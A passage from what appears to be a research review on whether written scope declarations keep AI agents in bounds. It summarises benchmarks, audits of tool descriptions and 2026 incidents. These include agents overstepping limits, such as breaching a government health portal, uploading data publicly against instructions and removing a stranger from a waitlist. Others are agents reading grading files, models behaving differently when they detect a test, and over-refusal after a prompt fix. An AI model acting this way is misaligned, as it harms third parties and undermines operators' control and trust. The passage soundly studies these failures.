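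| GLM-5.2 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4 | 20.0 | 60.6 | 66.9 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2 | 4.4 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2 | 4.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 |

The last column is there because the judge was too strict. A security expert reviewed 50 runs that the judge had reported and 50 that it had cleared, without knowing which were which. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 reports and found no violation in the other 50 runs. From this sample, Caldwell and colleagues estimated that the judge wrongly reports 9.5% of the runs that stay in scope and misses no violations. If *m* is the share of runs with a proved violation and *q* is the share of the remaining runs that the judge reports, the corrected violation rate is

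*m* + (1 − *m*) × (*q* − 0.095) / 0.905.

For Opus 4.8, *m* is 0.094 and *q* is 0.227, which gives a violation rate of about 22.6% and an adherence of 77.4%.

People find these judgments hard too. Five reviewers judged whether the agent had left its scope in each of an earlier set of 100 ScopeBench runs, and all five agreed on only 68. A regulator or court deciding whether an agent broke its operator's declaration could face the same difficulty, even with a complete record of what the agent did.

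Adding a few sentences of scope to the prompt stopped many runs that would otherwise have reached the code. Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of its runs without restrictions but 9.4% with a scope, and Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell from 71.1% to 32.2%. Confusion or ordinary failure could explain part of that drop, so Caldwell and colleagues do not use it to measure adherence.

More capable models were not consistently better or worse at staying in scope. Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more of its unrestricted runs than Sonnet 4.6, and its adherence was 35.6 points higher. Trinity Large Thinking had the best adherence, but it rarely completed a task even in unrestricted runs, so it may often have stayed in scope because it could not work out how to leave it. With only 30 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for adherence runs from 57% to 82% for Opus 4.8 and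 from 22% to 48% for Sonnet 4.6. Caldwell and colleagues call the results for individual models provisional.

Formal wording made no consistent difference. Across all eight models, the violation rates for the casual and formal versions of the brief differed by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval of about 5 points either way. Opus 4.8 broke the casual version 11.1 points more often, while Qwen3.6 broke the formal version 7.8 points more often, but 30 tasks are too few to tell whether either gap is real. The two versions also differed slightly in content because the formal one added some rules. These results give operators little reason to expect that rewriting a system prompt in the style of a contract will make an agent more obedient. Caldwell and colleagues recommend stating the scope clearly but relying on technical containment, monitoring and review to enforce it.

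Caldwell and colleagues also describe the limits of their test. It covers only web security, and it counts one harmless violation the same as a long series of destructive ones. Each result comes from a model running in one particular harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions, and a harness with stronger controls could produce better results. Most importantly, every task forces the agent to choose between achieving the goal and staying within the scope. They therefore regard their violation rates as an upper bound for work in which the agent also has a permitted way to finish.

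### A scope statement that fits the task exactly

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, three coding agents that do software work by running commands on a computer. Each agent did 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files.

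The original requests omitted many details. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the requester's files. With requests like this, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, as did 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request that named the permitted environment (such as development or production), owner and software component. One such statement might allow the agent to delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component. In 384 new runs, no agent attempted an action that the answer key marked as out of scope.

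The statements also raised the share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. The products' automatic approval checkers, which decide whether an agent may act without asking the user, also made fewer mistakes once the limits were explicit.

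But Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, so the rules in them were complete and correct. The agents still had to work out which files qualified, because the statements did not list them. An operator has no answer key and will probably forget some limits and get others wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements.

In the original results, the agents attempted 143 out-of-scope actions under the ordinary requests, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agents' tools had returned. So in most cases the agents were guessing at the limits.

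By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 384 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8%. That limit is optimistic because the rule assumes independent runs, and these covered only four kinds of job and eight scope statements.

Other studies also found that agents go wrong when a request does not identify its target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, using 32 versions of the instructions for each task that varied how clearly they described the action, the target and the possible damage. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents broke at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage barely made the agents less willing to act.

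Yang and colleagues' original requests show the same pattern. When a request named its target, Claude Code and Codex attempted something out of scope on 0% of requests, and Qwen Code did on 3%. When the request gave only a range of tickets and did not include the word "my", Claude Code did on 31% of requests, Codex on 75% and Qwen Code on 31%.

Clarifying only part of a scope may not keep an agent within it. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), Wang and colleagues clarified only the names of environments, and agents still acted on the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything, according to Yang and colleagues. A declaration that limits an agent to the development environment could therefore leave it free to delete a colleague's work there.

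Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, isolated the effect of the scope text most cleanly. They built 500 ordinary tasks and used only those that an agent could complete without breaking any limit. In one, an agent has to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Each task came in two versions, identical except for a block of text headed "Scope of consent". In a set of paired runs, Claude Code took unauthorised actions 0.0% of the time with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across products.

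Qu and colleagues regard this as a problem for test designers, because an agent that can read its limits no longer has to infer them from context. It is good news for an operator deciding whether to write the limits down. Without stated limits, agents often overreach even on harmless tasks. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, recorded unauthorised actions in about one in five ordinary coding tasks.

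### Why agents kept to one scope and broke the other

How specific the instructions were explains much of what happened within the operations tests, but probably not why their results differ so much from ScopeBench's, because ScopeBench's scope statements were also clear. An agent that changed the owner of a helpdesk ticket had read an instruction not to do so, whereas the agents that deleted a colleague's files in Yang and colleagues' original runs had no instruction against it.

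Whether agents could obey and still finish the task seems more important. Deleting only Alex's old files still fully completes the request, and knowing that the files must be Alex's helps the agent do it properly. Qu and colleagues' tasks could also be finished within the limits, and Claude Code stopped violating those limits once it could read them. In ScopeBench, by contrast, an agent that obeyed its scope always failed the task.

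The tasks also differ in how much they push an agent to exceed its scope. An agent tidying up old files gains nothing by deleting someone else's. A ScopeBench agent has a goal just outside its scope and up to 100 tool calls to look for it. The helpdesk instructions request only the code, so the agent has no obvious way to report that the scope kept it from getting the code.

This explanation is based on comparing tests that also differed in their models, fields of work and graders. A better test would keep the task and the scope the same and vary only whether a permitted way to finish exists. Caldwell and colleagues plan to add tasks that have both a permitted and a forbidden solution.

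If the explanation is right, the invoice agent will usually keep to "payments under $500" when a $450 bill arrives. It is more likely to break the limit when a supplier sends a bill for $1,900 and threatens to stop deliveries. Giving the agent a permitted way to deal with that bill, such as passing it to a named member of staff, would probably help more than stating the limit more firmly.

### Agents with a single purpose

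Many declarations describe a purpose instead of listing forbidden actions. Operators often put such a statement in a system prompt, for example telling an agent that it handles only supplier invoices. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to such a purpose. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the agent should and should not do, and included a standard reply for refusals and examples.

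Each agent then received questions both within and outside its job. The off-topic questions were factual questions from a standard exam-style test. Lei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each off-topic question to look like part of the agent's job while still asking for the same thing. For example, a bank's agent might receive a chemistry question worded as a customer's query.

Most models answered questions within their job and refused most undisguised off-topic questions, but many were more likely to answer off-topic questions that were disguised. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 98% of undisguised off-topic questions and 63% of disguised ones. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 70% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds.

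In a follow-up test on a human-resources agent, Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. The first added a line after each user message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The second told the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The table gives results for the first remedy on English questions. The overall score, out of 100, combines the share of on-topic questions answered with the average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic question.

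| Model | On-topic questions answered (%), before → after | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%), before → after | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 4.2 → 85.4 | +41.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 24.0 → 96.8 | +26.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 63.4 → 73.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 37.3 → 93.8 | −8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 69.3 | −12.7 |

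A one-line reminder turned Llama 3.3 from one of the worst models at this task into a fairly reliable one, but it also made two other models refuse a large share of the questions they were supposed to answer. Simplifying the question beforehand brought smaller gains for Llama 3.3 (23.3 points) and Qwen3 (18.1). It raised GPT-5's score by 3.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 3.7, and lowered Gemma 3's by 6.4. An operator would need to test either remedy on its own model and count both wrongly refused and wrongly accepted requests.

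These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The test also measures whether a model answers questions, which is easier to observe than what an agent does with its tools. For example, an invoice agent that refuses to discuss chemistry might still pay the wrong supplier.

### General warnings and persistent users

A general instruction to be careful is even vaguer than a statement of purpose. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on 12 models in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios. In one scenario, an agent supports a legal team, and a business partner is waiting for a contract to appear on a shared portal. The contract is incomplete and nobody has approved its publication. The agent can prepare a summary and ask for approval, or it can publish the contract. Another AI model plays a user who presses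 the agent to publish, adjusting its arguments to what the agent has done so far.

Each model went through every scenario twice, with a different version of its instructions each time. One version said that within normal scope the agent was "trusted to operate independently". The other said, "Actions outside normal operations are rare and strictly prohibited", and told the agent to pay attention to the safety risks of its actions. The instructions were otherwise the same, including a list of the agent's duties.

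Across both versions, a judging model rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. The warning lowered this rate for most models. It helped less when the danger came from misleading information or from errors that built up over many steps, and it made little difference to the Claude models, which rarely acted unsafely in either version. In the contract scenario, the warning did not say which actions counted as "outside normal operations", so an agent that believed publishing contracts was part of its job could read the warning and still publish them.

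Jia and colleagues did not include a version with neither sentence, so part of the gap could come from the expression of trust making agents bolder rather than the warning making them more careful. Their "unsafe" labels are also approximate. In a sample of 160 runs, individual human reviewers agreed with the judging model 78% of the time and with each other 80%.

These scenarios qualify the comparison with ScopeBench because every agent had a permitted, safe way to proceed, but this did not keep every model safe when the user kept pushing for an unsafe action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely in fewer than 10% of runs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 80%. When Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios on five models with a limit of ten turns instead of four, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

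Sonnet 4.6 was tested in several of these studies, with very different results. It was among the safest models in ForesightSafety-SAGE but had the lowest adherence in ScopeBench. In Qu and colleagues' tests, its rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on which coding product it ran in. An operator that declares "our agent stays in scope 98% of the time" therefore tells the reader very little unless it also names the model, the harness and the kind of task.

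### Agents that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. That may be wrong if the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. ScopeBench's tasks require a code in a format familiar from "capture the flag" contests, in which security specialists compete to find hidden codes. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a model that recognises the format might be more careful than it would be with a real client. It might instead treat the task as a game and cross boundaries it would otherwise respect. Their design cannot show which happens more often.

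Other tests have their own clues that they are tests, such as invented companies and simulated tools. If being tested changes a model's behavior equally with and without a scope statement, researchers can still learn from the difference between the two conditions, though neither rate would match real use.

The scope statement itself may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The heading "Scope of consent" strongly suggests that somebody is checking whether the agent respects consent. Some of the improvement that Qu and colleagues measured could therefore be a response to being watched, and the same statement might have less effect in routine work. Caldwell and colleagues suggest building tasks that do not depend on a hidden code. Records of agents doing real work would be better still, though real work is not set up so that a particular result proves a violation.

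### Limits that the agent never sees

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, compared agents' actions with rules that the agents could not see, whereas the tests described above changed what the agent read. They built 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law, mostly for teams of agents with different roles. The agents saw the goal, a description of their role and their tools, but not the detailed rules about which tools each role should use, which records it should open and what it should pass on. The researchers applied those rules only after each run had finished.

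A task starts with a score of 1 in each category and loses 0.15 for each minor violation and 0.30 for each serious one, so four serious violations bring it to the minimum of 0. Scores therefore reflect the number and severity of violations, not the percentage of runs in which agents stayed in scope. Across ten combinations of model and harness, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 for access to records and files and from 0.36 to 0.85 for the use of other tools. Every combination scored higher for other tools than for records and files. When a single agent did the work instead of a team, it scored 0.85 for access to records and files and 0.91 for other tools.

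Agents without detailed rules thus had particular trouble with data. Yang and colleagues' scope statements dealt with a similar problem, since the environment, owner and component all identify what an agent may act on rather than which tools it may use. A declaration that an agent "uses the customer database" omits whose records it may open, which is what a reader most needs to know.

Liu and colleagues' results are not evidence of disobedience, because an agent cannot obey a rule it has not seen. An agent is in much the same position when its operator files a declaration with a registry but leaves the limits out of the system prompt.

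An operator could run a small version of these experiments for limits that do reach the agent. It could give its invoice agent a few hundred bills, some above $500, with and without the sentence about the limit, and with and without a way to pass large bills to a person. That would show how much the sentence changes the agent's behaviour and whether it still works when obeying means leaving a bill unpaid. The operator would have to repeat the test after changing the model, the tools or the wording.

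The same method cannot measure the effect of a filing that the agent never reads, because the agent's input would be the same with or without the filing. Such a filing can work only through the other three routes (enforcement, outside readers and liability), so researchers would have to compare operators instead of prompts. For instance, they could require a randomly chosen half of a group of operators to file declarations, then compare what the two halves' agents do over the following months.

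## Measurements: whether declarations match what deployed agents and tools do

Developers have published thousands of statements about what skills, tools and agents do. The studies in this section check whether those statements are true, unlike experiments, in which researchers write the scope statement themselves and then watch what the agent does. The evidence is best for skills and tools, because researchers can download the code and compare it with the description. Companies usually run whole agents on their own servers, so outsiders can rarely check what a company declares about its agent.

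Skills and tools often don't match their declarations. Authors tend to overstate what their software will do for a user and leave out what else it can access.

### Skills: a list that restricts nothing

A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a task, and it can include scripts for the agent to run. Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The agent can then follow the skill's instructions with whatever access it already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub.

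Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run commands on the user's computer, 31% could send data over the internet, and 13% could read passwords or other credentials. They rated 5.4% as malicious or suspicious, so most skills with this access were probably written by people who mean no harm.

The standard format lets an author list tools in the skill's header. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers software could read, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared each list with what the skill's files would let an agent do.

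| The author's list, compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Only includes something extra | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

Of the lists, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of access that the skill could use. They most often left out running commands and connecting to the internet, and the unneeded access they most often included was file reading. The comparison covers only five kinds of access. The format has no checkable way to declare that a skill reads credentials, which a cautious user would especially want to know.

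The "allowed-tools" field approves tools in advance. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without asking the user, and every other tool remains available, although the field's name suggests that the agent may use only those listed. If a skill for the invoice agent lists only the mailbox tool, the agent can read the mailbox without asking. It can still call the payment tool, but it normally asks the user to confirm first.

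An omission from the list misleads anyone who reads it to find out what the skill can do, but it leaves the confirmation requests in place. An unnecessary entry removes a confirmation request, which makes the user's session less safe.

An author may leave the command line off the list because they want the user to confirm each command, which is cautious rather than deceptive. The 59% therefore measures how often a reader would go wrong by treating the list as a full account of what the skill can do, not how many authors meant to hide something.

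The figure also depends on the scanner, which used an AI model to infer each skill's capabilities from its files. Pandey and colleagues had no independent answers to check its inferences against. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner. When the researchers ran the skills in an isolated environment, 91 of those with lists used at least one of the five kinds of access, and 54 of them used one not on their list. This supports the main result, but most skills ran only once, and the researchers could not always separate a skill's actions from those of the agent running it.

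### Why Android developers made the opposite mistake

An Android app has a manifest, a file in which its developer lists the permissions the app needs, such as access to the camera or the user's contacts. The operating system blocks the app from using any permission not on the list. In 2011, researchers built Stowaway, a tool that compared the permissions Android apps requested with those their code could use, and found that developers often requested too many. According to Pandey and colleagues, studies of browser extensions and of apps for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant found the same tendency.

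Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, because a skill, unlike an Android app, can access far more than it lists. Which mistakes developers notice probably matters too. An Android developer who forgets the camera permission finds out when the app first tries to take a picture. One who requests access to contacts unnecessarily sees no error, and few users understood the permissions well enough to object. Developers therefore fix omissions but leave unnecessary requests in place. A skill's author who omits a tool sees at most another confirmation request, so it is easiest to list few tools or none.

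Enforcement guarantees that every action taken is a declared one (*T* ⊆ *D* in the earlier notation), even if the author was careless. Readers can therefore rely on an Android manifest as an upper limit on what the app does, although the app may need much less. A skill's list gives them no such limit.

The manifest sets only a coarse limit. An app with permission to read contacts and use the internet can send those contacts to anyone. The manifest does not cover the purpose of that access, which developers are meant to disclose in the privacy labels they write for app stores.

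Enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because neither marketplace's lists restrict anything, yet 88% of the lists on ClawHub left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Publishers on ClawHub also filled in the field almost twice as often (17.7% against 9.9%), so a marketplace with more declarations does not necessarily have better ones. A few prolific publishers may account for part of the gap, since one of them wrote 266 of the 6,309 skills.

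A better test would be for an agent's maker to start blocking every tool that a skill's list omits. Authors would then probably soon start listing more tools than their skills need. Developers have proposed at least four extensions to the skill format that would add fields for credentials, permissions and similar matters. These would let authors declare more, but if no software enforces the new fields, authors will still have little reason to make the list complete.

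Android developers faced no penalty for requesting more permissions than their apps needed. Operators would probably also ask for too much if a payment system took the invoice agent's limit from its declaration, unless they were penalized for declaring a broader scope.

### Tool descriptions that do not match the code

An agent's model relies on tool descriptions even more directly, because it uses them to choose which tool to call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers tools, such as one that saves a file or looks up a share price. The agent's software fetches each tool's name, description and list of inputs and passes them to the model. The model does not receive the tool's code, and the protocol has no built-in way to check that the description matches the code.

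Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in the programming language Python. Their definition of inconsistency compares what a tool is for and what else happens when it runs. Let *F* be the function that the description claims and *F*′ the function that the code performs. Let *E* be the side effects that the description discloses and *E*′ those that occur. The tool is inconsistent if

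*F* ≠ *F*′ or *E*′ ⊈ *E*.

A tool's function has to match its declaration exactly, but its side effects only have to be among those disclosed. A tool that warns that it changes files but never changes any would pass. Side effects include changing files or settings, using a lot of computing resources and sending sensitive data elsewhere.

In one harmless case, a tool's description offered local weather forecasts, but its code looked up currency exchange rates. Another tool, which submitted orders to a financial exchange, had a description that contained a false commitment, in the terms used for the invoice agent. It promised that the user would have to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders without approval.

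Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. Shi and colleagues used a model to compare the descriptions of the other 17,030 with their code and found 1,907 inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools compared and 9.93% of all the tools. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

The true rate may be slightly higher. Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the model's judgments by hand. Of 200 tools the model had called inconsistent, 8 were consistent, and of 200 it had called consistent, 5 were inconsistent. Applying those error rates to all 17,030 tools gives about 1,830 correctly identified inconsistent tools and 380 missed ones, or roughly 13% of the total. This estimate is rough because the 380 is extrapolated from only five errors.

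Shi and colleagues also count a description as inconsistent if it is too vague to show what the tool does. One read "Process some data", but the code only inserted two values into a fixed sentence. A court would have trouble calling that description untrue, just as it would with "assists with accounts payable".

The most common problem, accounting for 35% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that claimed functions the code did not have. Undisclosed side effects were the main problem for another 25%. Tool authors have a reason to emphasise what a tool can do. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models choosing between servers that did the same job picked the one whose description met the paper's quality standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The standard rewards accuracy, but a model that cannot see the code would presumably be just as likely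 to choose a tool that was clearly but falsely described.

Carelessness also explains much of the mismatch. In a sample of 10,831 servers, the same researchers found 3,449 that gave wrong meanings for a tool's inputs and 3,093 that omitted what a tool returns. Misdescribing an input doesn't attract customers, so developers have little reason to do it deliberately. Shi and colleagues suggest that some descriptions became wrong because developers changed the code and forgot to update the text.

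The cause of a false declaration may not matter much to an operator. If a payment tool's declaration wrongly lists an approval step, an invoice agent that relies on it could send money without anyone's approval. The agent's own declaration would then be false because of the mistake in the tool's.

### Missing safety labels

MCP lets authors attach several safety labels to a tool, including one that marks it as read-only and one that warns it may destroy data. Under the protocol's defaults, client software should assume that an unlabelled tool may change or delete things, which is close to Milgrom's "extreme skepticism".

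*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured how often server authors use these labels. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the JavaScript packages in the official MCP registry that run on the user's own computer. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or giving it login details. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start or respond properly, 53 needed login details and 2 were no longer available. The registry entries for the 150 that failed may have wrongly implied that a working tool existed, though some might have worked on a second attempt.

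The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no safety labels. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%, so a study of popular servers would understate how often labels are missing. Afsar counted the labels but did not test whether they were true.

Server authors put safety labels on either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122). This looks more like a habit, or a feature of the software they used, than a judgment about each tool. All 2,766 tools had valid technical definitions of their inputs, which agents' software needs to call a tool correctly. A tool still works without safety labels.

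If agents' software consistently treated unlabelled tools as dangerous, tool authors would have a good reason to label harmless read-only tools, because users would then face fewer warnings. Many authors leave the labels out, which suggests that doing so has little practical downside for them.

### Agent cards and what a signature can establish

A2A agent cards are much rarer, at least in public. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked the standard address on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. This method would miss any cards that companies keep in private directories.

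Two people read all 310 cards. After discussing the 10 on which they disagreed, they labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. They looked only for signs that the text might deceive or manipulate another agent, and did not check how the agents behaved. If the invoice agent's card listed a $500 payment limit but its login allowed $5,000, the card would still look benign.

AI models labelled the same cards very differently. GPT-5.5 flagged 89% of the 28 cards that the human readers had distrusted and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the benign cards. An agent that screens cards with a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 could turn away almost half of the honest providers.

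A provider can digitally sign its card with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed the card and that its text hasn't changed since. A reader who also knows which company the key belongs to knows who wrote the card.

But the signature is not tied to the agent's code, permissions or payment limit, so the check will succeed even if the provider signs a false card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat a card's origin and its trustworthiness as separate questions.

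A signature is still useful if the card turns out to be false. The provider can hardly deny having made the claim, and a customer who kept a copy can show exactly what the provider declared, which the customer has to prove to establish misstatement liability.

### What developers publish about whole agents

Most developers describe their agents in product pages, manuals and safety reports. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued what they could find about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in this group (eight for each of the 30 agents).

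| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Agent-specific safety evaluations had been published for only four of the agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and the software around the model. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the same model behaved very differently in different coding products.

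Developers published capability test results more often than safety test results. Nine agents had capability results, five had results from the developer's own safety tests, and three had documented testing by outsiders.

The platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the most missing information, partly because responsibility is split. The platform's developer cannot foresee every agent that a customer will build, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. If the company had built its invoice agent on such a platform, neither the company nor the developer alone could describe the whole agent.

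A developer with a blank entry may have done testing but kept the results private or shown them only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments. A sceptical reader in Milgrom's model would take the silence as a bad sign. But many of these agents come from large companies with plenty of customers, which suggests that buyers either do not see it that way or do not care enough to act on it.

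The Index cannot show whether the published information is accurate. Staufer and colleagues created accounts and used demonstrations to examine some agents' interfaces, but did not test how the agents behaved. The Index would record a manual's statement that an agent asks for approval before buying something, but not whether the agent does so. A developer could therefore appear completely transparent by filling in all 45 entries with false information.

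The Index mentions one case in which an outsider compared a declaration with behaviour. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic identities to get around blocks. Cloudflare could look for this because it handles traffic for many websites, whereas a single website owner would have seen only a few ordinary-looking visitors.

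### Incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that it was working on a health research task.

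The Australian government revealed the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI for disclosing the breach late. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

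OpenAI itself disclosed other cases, and *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own computer but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service.

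The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), described a smaller incident from August, caused by an assistant from an unnamed maker. A user had asked the assistant for a gym class. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not explicitly approved either action.

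Somebody objected to what each of these agents did, but that is not enough to show that a scope declaration failed. The gym's rules limited how early customers could book, and the user's wishes presumably did not include removing a stranger from a waiting list, but neither is a written statement by the operator about what the agent would do.

The Medicare breach is similarly ambiguous to an outsider who hasn't seen the agent's instructions. If they told the agent to use only public files, the breach is evidence that a written limit can fail, which is a reason to distrust such limits. If they contained no such limit, the breach is closer to Yang and colleagues' original requests, in which agents often overreached because nobody had stated the limits, and it is a reason to write them.

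The spreadsheet case is better evidence because the limit is on record. The agents were told to use local files and broke that instruction when a fault blocked the permitted way to finish. This resembles ScopeBench, where agents also had to choose between obeying and completing the task. But the spreadsheet case is a single case, and it doesn't show how often other agents with the same instruction followed it.

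Incident reports rarely compare tasks done under a written scope with tasks done without one. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in a year, 950,000 of them under a written scope, and 100 incidents become public, 80 of which involved a written scope. There would be one incident for about every 12,000 tasks with a scope and one for every 2,500 without, but the count of 80 alone could make scopes seem useless. Even the difference in rates might arise because careful operators both write scopes and take other precautions.

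*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not wanted. It judged these cases against the users' expectations, which the users might never have written down, and warns that posts cannot show how common the failures are. In the paper's separate study of 73 experienced users, the failures that people considered most serious were also those they thought hardest to notice. The worst breaches of scope may therefore be missing from public complaints, however many are collected.

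Companies also decide which incidents to disclose, so one that monitors thoroughly and reports frankly may look worse than one that never checks. OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what developers intended, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to publish a framework for such reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not cover these incidents.

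Even a frank company may have incomplete records. Bühler and colleagues point out that an agent's log might show that it ran a script but omit which files the script read and which websites it contacted. Their software records this activity from outside the agent, at the operating-system level. They ran Codex on 77 tasks with three models, three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests, they found activity that the results alone would not have revealed. In 18% of cases, some activity was unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade its work.

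A record of this kind could show whether the invoice agent contacted a second payment service that its declaration did not mention. To judge the declaration, an investigator would also need its exact wording on that day and the instructions the model received.

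## Studies of readers: why mandatory disclosures often fail to inform

Even an accurate declaration helps a bank or customer only if someone reads and uses it. Little research covers how people use scope declarations for AI agents. But governments have required similar statements about loans, medicines, restaurants and software for decades, and researchers have studied how people respond to them.

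The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring one party to give another information before a decision usually fail. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the facts that matter, and the company must state them accurately and clearly. The reader must then notice the statement, understand it and act on it.

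A disclosure leads to a better decision only if all five steps succeed. If each succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, only about a third of disclosures would do so (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perfecting one step, for example by requiring plainer language, would raise the figure only to 41%. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the politics of passing disclosure laws, companies' weak incentives to disclose well, and readers' limited ability to use what they receive.

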